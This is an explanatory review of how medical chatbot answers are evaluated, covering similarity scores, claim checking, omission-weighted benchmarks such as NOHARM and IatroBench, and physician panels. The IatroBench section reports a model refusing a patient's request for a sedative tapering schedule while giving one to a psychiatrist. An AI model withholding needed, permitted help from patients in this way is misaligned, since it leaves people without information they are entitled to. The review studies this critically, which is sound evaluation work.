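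Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore agreed with human ratings better than BLEU did on machine translation and image captions. Those tasks suit a similarity score because the original sentence or picture largely determines what a good output contains, whereas a patient's question can be answered well in many more ways.

### How well similarity scores match expert ratings

Olatunji and colleagues used BERTScore to compare models' free-text answers with reference answers. They report that every model scored between 0.86 and 0.89, but in their detailed results six of the 30 models scored lower, down to 0.79. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions varied much more, from 17% to 79%. The researchers concluded that BERTScore was of limited use and left the judgment of open answers to clinicians.

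A narrow range is not a serious fault in itself. Even unrelated sentences get high raw BERTScores, so Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling with the average score *b* of randomly paired sentences:

rescaled score = (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

If *b* were 0.83, scores of 0.86 and 0.89 would become 0.18 and 0.35. The gap looks bigger, but the order of the models stays the same.

In AfriMed-QA, the bigger problem is the order in which BERTScore ranks the models. OpenBioLLM 8B, which got 45% of the experts' multiple-choice questions right, had a slightly higher BERTScore than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 78%. JSL MedLlama 8B had the highest BERTScore, 0.89, but clinicians who rated the correctness of short answers without knowing their source ranked it ninth out of ten. They rated Mistral 7B highest, and its BERTScore was about 0.87. The clinicians' average ratings for these two models were close,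 4.59 and 4.75 out of 5, so their ranking is also uncertain, but it doesn't support BERTScore's ranking.

MORQA allows a more direct test because Yim and colleagues had expert ratings for individual answers. Its English questions come from three collections, on skin conditions, wounds and general health. The table shows how strongly each measure's scores correlate with the experts' overall ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each figure is the average of three standard correlation coefficients.

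| Measure | Skin | General health | Wounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| BLEURT | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings from the response and the reference answer, did well on skin questions but was almost useless on general health. BERTScore was as good as the model judges on general health but much worse on wounds. The judges' advantage is mainly their consistency across the three collections, since none of their correlations is high.

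On Chinese questions from online consultations, BERTScore even scored higher than the judges (0.36 versus about 0.30). Yim and colleagues attribute this to shorter answers. Another likely reason is that the Chinese ratings measured consistency with the reference answers, which is close to what a similarity score calculates, whereas the English-speaking doctors could depart from the reference.

The wound questions each had reference answers from several physicians, so Yim and colleagues could treat one physician's answer as a response and compare it with the others. In English, the physicians' answers averaged a BERTScore of 0.66 and a ROUGE-L of 0.44, while GPT-4o's averaged 0.66 and 0.45. The experts, however, accepted 97.5% of one another's answers and gave GPT-4o's an average of 0.86 out of 1. The automatic scores slightly favour GPT-4o, whose answers had three references to match instead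 of two, but neither measure reflected the clear difference the experts saw.

Collecting more reference answers only sometimes helps. With GPT-4o as the judge, going from one reference to three raised the correlation with expert ratings from 0.32 to 0.38 on wound questions but lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on skin questions. Yim and colleagues suspect the skin references varied too much, sometimes giving several different answers to the same question.

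The 0.47 agreement with clinicians that Pakull and colleagues quote for a jury of models comes from *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025). In the same comparison, BERTScore's agreement with clinicians was 0.44, ROUGE-L's was 0.36, and clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43, all as intraclass correlations. This is weak evidence for the jury, because the comparison covered only 56 answers and the 95% confidence interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69. BERTScore did slightly better than the jury on patients' questions, and ROUGE-L did better on clinical notes. The case for replacing similarity scores with model judges therefore rests more on MORQA.

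Similarity scores work best where experts write to a common pattern. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) examined reports on dental CT scans and found absolute correlations of 0.53 to 0.56 between clinicians' preferences and two such scores, BLEU and ROUGE-L. The paper recommends these scores for quick screening, with experts still checking safety and correctness. Similarity scores can also form part of a larger score. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) ranked 28 systems that answered patients' questions about their hospital stays. Half of each system's overall score came from six measures of similarity to a clinician's answer. The other half depended on whether the system had cited the right sentences in the patient's record, which makes it harder for a well-phrased but unfounded answer to score well.

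An average correlation does not show which errors a measure misses. In tests on medical reports, *ReEvalMed* (2025) found that ROUGE-L penalised harmless changes of wording, while BERTScore tolerated them but was also too lenient on clinically important errors. *MedMeta* (2026) tested the negation example on a large scale. Models wrote the conclusions of meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) from either the correct source studies or versions with the findings negated. Gemini 2.5 Flash's conclusions had an average BERTScore of 0.855 with the correct sources and 0.845 with the negated ones. Four of the six model configurations scored higher with the negated sources, though all these differences are small enough to be noise.

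A model's answer can also score well by matching unsupported facts in the reference answer. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) compared models' hospital discharge summaries with physicians' own. Most facts in the physicians' summaries had no identifiable support in the records the models received. For a general-purpose model, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49 with reproducing these unsupported facts and at only 0.10 with recovering the supported ones. A model could therefore raise its score more by writing what physicians typically write than by reporting what was in the record.

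Some medical researchers still use these measures. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) grades corrections to errors in medical text by averaging ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT, although a correction may be a single word. Warner and colleagues dropped ROUGE-L and BERTScore from Medmarks in favour of model judges. They said that ROUGE-L fails on synonyms and abbreviations, and that BERTScore lacks the world knowledge of a modern language model.

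### Splitting a long question into short ones

A different repair keeps the answer key and changes the question. The developer breaks the explanation into facts and asks about each one separately. For the woman on warfarin, the questions and keys might be:

- Should someone on warfarin take ibuprofen for pain? (No)
- Which common painkiller is usually safer? (Paracetamol or acetaminophen)
- Can several weeks of daily paracetamol raise or lower the INR? (Raise)
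- Which two colours of stool can be a sign of bleeding? (Red and black)

Scoring is exact again. It also shows which fact a model lacks, whereas a low mark for a whole explanation may not. A few fixed formats remove most of the problems with wording.

A model that does well on the short questions may still explain badly. The third question mentions paracetamol and the INR, so the model only has to supply the direction of the effect. A model could answer all four questions correctly and still give the woman Answer A, because nothing in her question would prompt it to mention the INR or the colour of her stools.

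Models can also get a fact wrong when asked for several at once, even if they get it right when asked for it alone. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) took five facts from each of 600 Wikipedia articles. They asked 16 models for each fact on its own and then for all five in one longer question. Nearly all the models were more accurate on the single questions. For most models, 73% to 78% of facts were either right both times or wrong both times, and the remaining quarter or so were right in only one format.

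In the longer answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Harder facts coming later in the list may explain part of this drop. The models were also more likely to get a fact right after a run of correct ones, which the paper calls momentum. A simpler explanation is that models know some topics better than others, especially as half of the articles were among the most viewed and half among the least. The comparison between formats avoids both problems because it uses the same facts each time.

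The experiment used small open models with at most 12 billion parameters and asked about general knowledge, so the gap may be narrower for today's leading medical chatbots. But its long questions asked for all five facts by name, while a model answering a patient must first work out which facts she needs.

Short questions leave the choice of what matters to the developer. They also cannot test emphasis, since an answer may contain every required fact and still put the advice about ibuprofen after six paragraphs of knee exercises. They can only partly test whether an answer suits the patient. A developer can write one set of questions for a person who needs a single tablet and another for a person with arthritis, but then the developer, rather than the model, has decided what matters for each of them.

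Short questions are more useful alongside the long one than in place of it. If a model answers the INR question correctly but omits the warning from its advice to the woman, it had the relevant information and failed to use it. If it also gets the short question wrong, it probably lacked that information. To tell these cases apart, someone still has to read the long answer and decide whether it contains the warning.

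## Checking an answer claim by claim, and the problem of omissions

Claim checking looks at the long answer itself, one statement at a time. The usual procedure comes from FActScore, a system that researchers built in 2023 to check computer-written biographies. It has four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims that make sense on their own.
2. Look for evidence on each claim, for example in medical literature, in the patient's record or in what the checking model already knows.
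3. Label each claim as supported or not supported.
4. Report precision, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

A language model normally does both the splitting and the labelling.

Answer A, the chatbot's reply to the woman on warfarin, makes four claims, one per sentence. The first sentence is an instruction, which is neither true nor false, so the splitter has to turn it into a statement such as "People who take warfarin should avoid ibuprofen". In the second sentence, the splitter has to replace "the two" with the names of the drugs. The evidence supports all four claims, so the precision of Answer A is 4/4, or 100%.

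### Claims that lose their conditions

If the splitter had written "People should avoid ibuprofen", that claim would be false and the score would fall to 3/4, even though Answer A had not changed.

In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) found many such errors when they used FActScore's method on medical answers. One answer stated that if certain tests are rare, "they may recommend that you see a specialist". The splitter turned this condition into the claim "The tests are rare" and dropped it from the recommendation. Two annotators reviewed the claims from three answers and found only 14 of FActScore's 75 claims usable, while 17 had lost a condition or qualifier. With instructions and examples written for medical text, the splitter produced 39 claims from the same answers, and 28 were usable.

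Three answers are a tiny sample, and splitting can work much better than this. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reports problems with the splitting in 11 of 120 text segments (9%). Most were minor, and correcting them by hand hardly changed the average score.

The choice of splitter and evidence matters a good deal. Huang and colleagues took 300 doctors' replies from a Reddit forum, had a language model rewrite them in the style of a chatbot, and scored the same 300 answers in different ways:

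| Splitter | GPT-4o's own knowledge | OpenBioLLM's own knowledge | The doctor's original reply | Medical literature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FActScore | 32% | 84% | 81% | 45% |
| MedScore | 70% | 95% | 93% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 82% | 94% | 94% | 65% |

OpenBioLLM, a model trained on medical text, gave high scores partly because it accepted most of the badly split claims as true. Scores from checking claims against the literature were low largely because the search often found no relevant passage, so even true claims counted as unsupported. VeriScore extracted only about four claims per answer, compared with MedScore's 14, and it extracted none from 44 answers, which then dropped out of its average. A factuality score of 70% or 95% therefore means little unless the reader knows how the answers were split into claims and what evidence the claims were checked against.

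Splitting can also hide a false connection between two true claims. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman, "Your clinic checks your INR because ibuprofen interferes with platelets." The clinic does check her INR and ibuprofen does interfere with platelets, so both claims pass, but the "because" is wrong. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by keeping related clauses together. They took 276 long answers in which physicians had labelled 5,755 single claims, and grouped the claims by hand into 2,524 short passages.

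Grouping claims raised the best verifier's F1 score for detecting false statements from 0.32 to 0.43. That verifier was GPT-5.4. Among the passages that combined several claims, the gain was largest for chains of causes and conditions. But when software grouped the claims using the team's main method, four of the six verifiers did worse than with single claims.

Even an F1 of 0.43 is low. A verifier would get about that score if it found half of the false statements and only 38% of the statements it flagged were actually false. Searching the web and PubMed, a database of medical research, barely helped, raising F1 from 0.49 to 0.50 on a smaller test set. F1 reached 0.55 only when the verifier could skip the 40% of passages it was least certain about.

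### True in general, but wrong for this patient

"Ibuprofen relieves the pain of a sore knee" is true, so including it in an answer to the woman on warfarin would add a supported claim, but it might also lead her to take the drug. To capture such cases, Iqbal and colleagues labeled each passage for both whether it is true in general and whether it is right for the patient who asked.

The labels differed for 124 passages, or 4.9%. Annotators marked 13.6% of passages false in general but only 10.5% false for the patient, so roughly 100 of the 124 must have been false in general and right for the patient. "You should avoid ibuprofen" is a statement of this kind. Only about 20 passages, less than 1% of the total, can have been true in general and wrong for the patient, even though the paper presents the patient label mainly as a way to catch such advice. These figures are rough, because the annotators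 were not physicians and agreed less on the patient label (kappa 0.47) than on the general one (0.66). Still, the figures suggest that a verifier that ignores the patient will reject sound advice more often than it passes unsuitable advice, although passing unsuitable advice may be more dangerous.

The label a verifier gives a claim can also depend on which evidence it retrieves. A verifier that finds only the UK statement about occasional doses of paracetamol would support the claim that paracetamol is safe with warfarin, while one that finds only the warning about prolonged use might reject it. The correct label depends on how long the woman will take paracetamol.

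### VeriFact

The evidence is better defined when the text is about one patient's stay in hospital, because most of what happened should be in the record. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compares such a text with the patient's own notes. It splits both into short statements and, in its best versions, retrieves the 50 statements from the notes that are most relevant to each claim in the text. A model judge then labels the claim "supported" if the notes fully back it, "not supported" if they contradict it or back it only in part, and "not addressed" if they do not mention the matter.

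The test used two hospital-stay summaries for each of 100 patients, one written by the patient's clinician and one by a language model. Three clinicians labelled each statement. The majority label counted as the truth, and further clinicians settled three-way splits. The first round took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070 labelled statements.

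On single claims from model-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' labels 88.8% of the time, almost the same as the highest agreement between clinicians, 88.5%. These figures do not strongly support the preprint's conclusion that VeriFact probably exceeds the average clinician at this task. The preprint's higher figure for VeriFact, 92.7%, is for whole sentences rather than single claims. Pakull and colleagues report agreement of up to 93.2% from the published version.

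The two percentages also measure different things. VeriFact's is its agreement with a majority vote, which removes many individual mistakes, while the clinicians' is the agreement between two individuals who both make mistakes. If each clinician matched the truth 94% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 0.94 × 0.94 = 88% of claims. Under those assumptions, a typical clinician was more accurate than VeriFact on single claims and about as accurate on whole sentences.

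Most statements in the model-written summaries were supported, so a high overall percentage doesn't show how well a system finds the unsupported ones. For individual claims that at least one of the three clinicians had marked "not supported", the clinicians' agreement fell to 34% and AC1 to 0.09. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because the selection excludes every claim that all three found supported. Still, the labels are least certain for the claims a safety check most needs to catch.

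Chung and colleagues describe two other weaknesses. First, VeriFact can match a test with the wrong condition when it splits text into claims. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out, and VeriFact produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes, which such a scan cannot show. Second, VeriFact treats everything in the record as true. If a clinician corrects a wrong diagnosis, older notes may still contain it, and VeriFact can retrieve them as evidence.

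### Precision and coverage

Huang et al. and Chung et al. both acknowledge that their methods cannot detect omissions. These methods check only the claims that appear in an answer. To measure omissions, a grader needs a list of required points. Coverage (called recall earlier) is the share of those points that the answer contains.

Answer A covers three of the five required points and omits the INR warning and the signs of bleeding. Its fourth claim, about the labelled dose, is true but is not one of the required points. The table compares Answer A with two other versions. One is its first sentence alone, and the other is a longer answer that adds both missing warnings and the false claim that ibuprofen stops the body from absorbing warfarin.

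| Answer | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First sentence only | 1/1 (100%) | 1/5 (20%) | 0.33 |
| Answer A | 4/4 (100%) | 3/5 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Longer version | 6/7 (86%) | 5/5 (100%) | 0.92 |

Precision alone ranks the longer version last, although it is the only one that mentions the INR and the signs of bleeding. Tuning a model to maximise precision would train it to make only a few safe claims. Coverage alone has the opposite fault, since a model could raise it by including as many claims as possible.

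The benchmark *K-QA* (2024) was an early attempt to measure both omissions and false claims. It was built from 1,212 questions that patients had asked on an online clinical platform. Doctors listed the statements that each answer must have. One score counts how many of these a model's answer covers, and the other counts how many of the doctors' statements it contradicts. The second score can miss a false claim on any subject the doctors did not write about.

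### NOHARM

Neither precision nor coverage distinguishes a trivial mistake from a dangerous one. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, weighted each mistake by the harm it could cause. The 100 cases in their benchmark, NOHARM, ten from each of ten specialties, are based on electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care physician sends a specialist a written question about a patient. Physicians changed details to protect patients' identities. Specialists also chose ten alterations to each case that should not change the right advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, to produce 1,000 variants.

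The researchers asked eight language models to suggest both good and bad actions for each case, and merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 actions. Three physicians rated every action on a nine-point scale. A score of 7 to 9 means a good answer should recommend the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A score of 1 to 3 means a good answer should not recommend the action, so recommending it is an error of commission. Scores of 4 to 6 are for uncertain cases. The potential harm of an error is mild at 3 or 7, moderate at 2 or 8, and severe at 1 or 9, but an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

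A severe error has 24 times the weight of a mild one, and a moderate error has eight times the weight. Suppose physicians rated omitting the advice to avoid ibuprofen as a severe error, omitting either the INR warning or the signs of bleeding as a moderate one, and omitting either the bleeding risk or the suggestion to take paracetamol instead as a mild one. The weights would add up to 24 + 8 + 8 + 1 + 1 = 42. An answer that made every point except the advice to avoid ibuprofen would have an ordinary coverage of 4/5, or 80%, but a weighted coverage of 18/42, or 43%.

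Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. For comparison, the researchers scored a hypothetical clinician who does nothing, which could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested. Yet checking an empty answer claim by claim would reveal no errors, because it contains no claims.

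The clinical tools did best as a group. Every system did worse on the altered cases, although the right advice was the same. Asking for a complete answer improved the general-purpose models, which suggests that some of their omissions occurred because the original prompt didn't ask for completeness.

The share of omissions also depends on the grading method. A model judge matched each response to the list of actions, and often scored an action as missing if the response implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions were about counselling and follow-up, which both models and physicians may treat as outside their role. The judge agreed with physicians slightly more closely (kappa 0.80) than they agreed with one another (0.78), so it was probably not much stricter than they were. The harm rates estimate what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly, and do not count injuries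 to real patients.

Physicians left things out too. In a randomised study, 101 generalists wrote plans for six cases each, and their plans scored higher when they had access to an AI model. But they often omitted good recommendations the model had given them. If they had added everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and the model's.

### IatroBench

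NOHARM's main score combines the two kinds of error. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores them separately, from 0 to 4 for harm by omission and from 0 to 3 for harm by commission. Each of its 60 scenarios also has a checklist of six to eight critical actions. Gringras, a physician, wrote scenarios in which the help a patient needs is likely to conflict with a model's safety training, so the results do not show how often models withhold information in ordinary use.

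In one scenario, a patient has ten days' supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Their psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, and their family doctor will not prescribe the drug. The patient asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule in all five graded responses, though it warned against stopping abruptly and suggested where to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule all five times. Its average omission score was 2.0 for the patient and 0.2 for the psychiatrist. The refusal is easier to defend than it looks from these scores, because ten days is too short for a safe full reduction, according to the reference answer. But grading the responses for commission alone would miss the difference between what the patient and the psychiatrist received.

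The design called for two model judges to score each of 3,600 responses from six models. Gemini 3 Flash scored the responses directly, while Claude Opus 4.6 first marked each critical action as present, partly present or missing. Gringras had both judges' scores for the same text in 767 cases. Claude found some harm by omission in 551 of them, and Gemini gave 477 of those 551 (86.6%) a score of zero. The average score was 1.06 from Claude and 0.15 from Gemini, and their agreement was hardly better than chance (kappa = 0.014).

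This disagreement affected the conclusions about individual models. In 22 pairs of scenarios, a patient and a doctor asked about the same problem. Both judges found more omissions in the answers to patients, but they disagreed about which models had the larger gap between patients and doctors. When Claude was the judge, its own answers had the largest gap, 0.65 points, and Meta's Llama 4 had a gap of 0.38. When Gemini was the judge, the gap was 0.06 for Claude and 0.83 for Llama 4.

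Two physicians graded 100 responses without knowing which model had written them. Their weighted kappas with Gemini were 0.57 and 0.75, compared with 0.58 between the two of them. This agreement is only limited support for Gemini's scores, because the physicians used Gemini's scoring instructions, under which a refusal gets at most 1 if it directs the person to help they can use. Gringras attributes the low scores to this rule, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude still gave scores about half a point higher than Gemini did in a separate test where both followed the same instructions. Only seven of the 100 responses also had a score from Claude's detailed procedure, too few to tell whether physicians using the same checklist would have found the omissions that Claude did.

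## Physician review and why physicians disagree

Even when a program checks the claims in an answer, researchers judge the program against physicians' labels. Physicians can also grade the answers directly. A physician who reads all of Answer A can see both that its advice is sound and that the INR warning is missing. But physician review is expensive, and another physician may grade the same answer differently.

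*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated models' answers on health. Panels generally had five members or fewer, most often clinicians from a single specialty. They commonly used five-point scales or the researchers' own rubrics, and the names and definitions of the qualities they rated varied considerably between studies. A 4 for accuracy in one study may therefore mean something different from a 4 in another.

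### Designing a panel

Researchers who recruit colleagues can train them and answer their questions, but the panel may share the habits of one hospital. Recruiting more widely avoids this, though few people respond. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked practising US physicians to judge answers to questions from their own specialties. OpenEvidence, whose tool was one of the four systems tested, emailed 12,000 physicians. Only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

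Graders may also favour or distrust an answer if they know a machine wrote it. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) compared a GPT-4-based bot with clinic staff at the Mayo Clinic on 157 messages from prostate cancer patients. In the first round, graders saw the two replies together and knew which was which. They found the comparison difficult and asked to grade replies without knowing the source, although this meant more work. Even when reviewers are not told which model wrote each answer, as in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, they may be able to recognise some models by their style.

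Blinding can also hide information that graders need. In the study by Feng and colleagues, about two thirds of the physicians saw no citations, because citations might have revealed which tool wrote the answer. They still had to say which answer had better sources, and OpenEvidence had its largest lead on this question. They may have relied on guidelines named in the text, or they may have assumed that an answer they liked overall also had good sources (a halo effect).

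The rating format determines what a panel can report. On a single five-point scale, one physician might give Answer A a 4 because everything in it is right, and another might give it a 2 because the INR warning is missing. The scores alone would not show why they disagreed. Using separate scales for different aspects of an answer shows more but takes longer. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), blinded panels rated answers to 507 Kenyan cases on 11 aspects, including accuracy, safety and suitability for the local setting.

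Narrow yes-or-no criteria leave less room for interpretation than scales do. In tests on diabetes, heart disease and obesity, *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* found that raters agreed with each other more when they used such criteria than when they used scales, and took about half as long. But the criteria take time to write. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, each case took 8 to 16 physician-hours to write and another 2 to 4 to check. Graders also cannot record a fault that no criterion covers.

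In a paired comparison, the grader only has to choose the better of two answers. The best direct test of this format comes from law. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to produce documents of three intended quality levels for 30 legal tasks. Experienced lawyers scored some documents against rubrics and compared others in pairs. The paired judgements had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for rubric scores, and took less than half the time. The difference was smaller for single judgements, which matched the intended order 67% of the time in pairs and 54% with rubrics. Guessing would match it 50% of the time.

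A paired comparison does not show whether either answer is safe. Suppose two physicians compare Answer A with the longer version, which adds the two warnings Answer A omits but also makes a false claim about how ibuprofen affects warfarin. One may choose Answer A because it contains no errors, and the other may choose the longer version because the warnings are important and the error is harmless. Both choices are reasonable, but the recorded preference does not show that one answer omits warnings and the other contains an error.

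### How many raters, and what to do when they split

The average of several ratings is more reliable than a single one because some of the raters' errors cancel out. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, as an intraclass correlation, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports reliabilities for the average of five experts, ranging from 0.748 for advice on how to take a treatment to 0.940 for Western diagnoses. A reliability of 0.748 for the average of five experts implies about 0.37 for a single expert and 0.64 for the average of three. Readers who see only the figure for five may think the individual experts were much more consistent than they were.

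Paying for extra raters leaves less money for questions. If more questions are available, 600 ratings measure a model's average score more precisely when they cover 600 questions once each than when three physicians each rate answers to the same 200. But a single rating is a weak basis for judging a particular answer, and researchers need judgments of individual answers when they test a language model as a grader.

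When raters disagree, researchers can average their scores, take a vote, ask them to discuss the answer or bring in someone else. Two experts in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* gave each of 360 responses a score out of 24 and differed on 125. The researchers averaged the two scores for most of these and asked a third expert to decide the 18 with the largest gaps. This saves time but lets one person decide the most disputed scores. The reviewers in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* discussed their differences until they agreed. Discussion can correct a slip, but the more confident reviewer may also sway the other, and the final score doesn't show that they disagreed.

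An additional vote usually produces a verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, one more physician rating per answer settled 91.6% of the 2,770 flashcard answers that were still unresolved. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite research on hospital teams to argue that a group's decision is not necessarily right.

### Two blind comparisons with opposite results

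On 12 June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published a study in Nature Medicine that compared three general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two clinical tools (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI). *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the team first used 500 questions from MedQA and HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations, and had three AI models grade the responses. The journal's reviewers objected that general-purpose models had trained on the answers to such questions. The team then added 100 questions based on physicians' real queries and recruited 12 physicians, who did not know which system had produced each answer. Three physicians graded each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and avoidance of harm. The general-purpose models did better than the clinical tools.

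Feng and colleagues ran their survey later the same month and got the opposite result. They compared OpenEvidence with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the NYU Langone team had also tested, and with newer GPT and Claude models. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7% of comparisons, and it also led on the other four qualities the physicians judged. The designs differed in several ways:

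| | NYU Langone | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of questions** | An organisation's ChatGPT system | OpenEvidence |
| **Physicians** | 12 from one institution | 149 from 36 states |
| **Matched to questions by specialty** | Not as far as is known | Yes |
| **Format** | Each answer alone, four-point scale | Two answers side by side |
| **Number of ratings** | Three per answer | About two comparisons per question |
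| **Better rated** | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

In both studies, the questions came from physicians who already used the kind of system that was rated higher. People may ask different tools different questions, so each study may have favoured the system its questions came from. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also led on 187 HealthBench questions, though by only 14.1 points on accuracy.

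Both studies also face questions about independence. OpenEvidence collected the data for the study it won, although the researchers have no affiliation with the company and have published the questions and ratings. OpenEvidence accuses the NYU Langone team of failing to disclose a conflict of interest. Oermann told Spichak that the team stands by its study and disclosed the relevant interests.

The two studies cannot show which format is more reliable, but the second shows that physicians still disagree a good deal when they compare answers in pairs. Feng and colleagues report agreement of 74% to 77% between physicians who saw the same pair of answers. They counted two ratings as agreeing if they were no more than one step apart on a five-step scale, which would happen 52% of the time if both physicians chose at random. Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the qualities and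 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. Feng and colleagues call the higher values "moderate to high", but they are "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

### Do physicians prefer long or fluent answers?

Physicians may also respond to how an answer reads. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, who was not involved in the NYU Langone study, told Spichak that an overall judgement favours general-purpose models because they are more fluent and conversational. The study did not test this explanation.

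The evidence on length is better. Feng and colleagues found that every system won more often than it lost on accuracy and completeness when its answer was the longer of the two. A longer answer may deserve to win on completeness, but it is less clear why it should win on accuracy, since each additional claim could be wrong. GPT-5.5 had the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and came last on accuracy, so length may have hurt its ranking. Length cannot explain why OpenEvidence beat Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long. The analysis also does not separate length from quality, since an answer may be longer because it contains more useful information.

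Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which model-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. However, a pleasant tone does not always raise scores for other qualities. In the final round at the Mayo Clinic, clinicians rated the bot's replies higher only for empathy, and the clinic staff's replies higher for completeness, correctness and clarity. Both kinds of reply averaged about 130 words, so length played little part in these ratings.

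### What 60,896 verdicts show

The largest analysis of disagreement is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). It uses 60,896 verdicts that OpenAI collected to check its grading of HealthBench. In each verdict, a physician judged whether a response met one criterion. The verdicts came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 response-criterion pairs. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs.

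To find out where the differences come from, Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. About 77% of verdicts were "met", and their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) was about 0.18. A statistical model then divided this variance into three parts:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

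The physician's share measures how much stricter some graders are than others overall. Its square root is 0.066, so a typical physician's pass rate differed from the average by about 7 percentage points. Pass rates varied more across criteria, typically by about 17 points, because some criteria are harder to meet. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual graders lowered disagreement by only 0.06 points. Replacing strict or lenient physicians would therefore reduce disagreement very little.

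The remaining 81.8% depends on the case. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute it to noise, both because physicians react differently to the same case and because one physician may judge the same case differently on another day. But it must also include differences between responses that physicians agree on. If everyone agrees that one response gives the INR warning and another does not, the first gets "met" verdicts and the second gets "not met". This variation is also part of the residual because the statistical model has no term for the individual case.

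The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the 81.8% residual is disagreement between physicians. Two physicians grading the same case differ about 22% of the time. The variance of verdicts within a case is half of that, 0.11, or about 62% of the total variance. Subtracting the 2.4% due to general strictness leaves roughly 60% for disagreement over particular cases, which is still by far the largest part. The other 22 points or so are differences between responses that physicians recognise in common.

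### Which answers divide physicians

Most characteristics that Borgohain and Mariathas tested predicted disagreement poorly. The choice of criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of its variation. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how much physicians disagreed. Physicians who graded within their own specialty did not agree noticeably more, but the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could have missed an effect.

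Disagreement was most common on answers of middling quality. Borgohain and Mariathas measured a response's quality by the share of its verdicts that were "met", and disagreement fell to 1.9% for responses with a share above 94%. This is partly arithmetic, because a response with almost no "not met" verdicts can contain little disagreement. When they excluded the case itself from the quality calculation, the relationship was weaker but still clear. The evidence that physicians agree on clearly bad responses is less direct, because the lowest group reported, with 38.5% disagreement, includes every response with a share below one half and so mixes bad responses with middling ones.

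Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when two groups of physicians graded the same 82,500 criteria. The physicians often agreed least on plausible responses that left something implicit, such as a limit on a medicine or a plan for follow-up. For example, Answer A tells the woman to keep to the dose on the label, and US paracetamol labels tell people on warfarin to ask a doctor or pharmacist first. One physician might accept this as an indirect warning, while another would want the warning in the answer itself.

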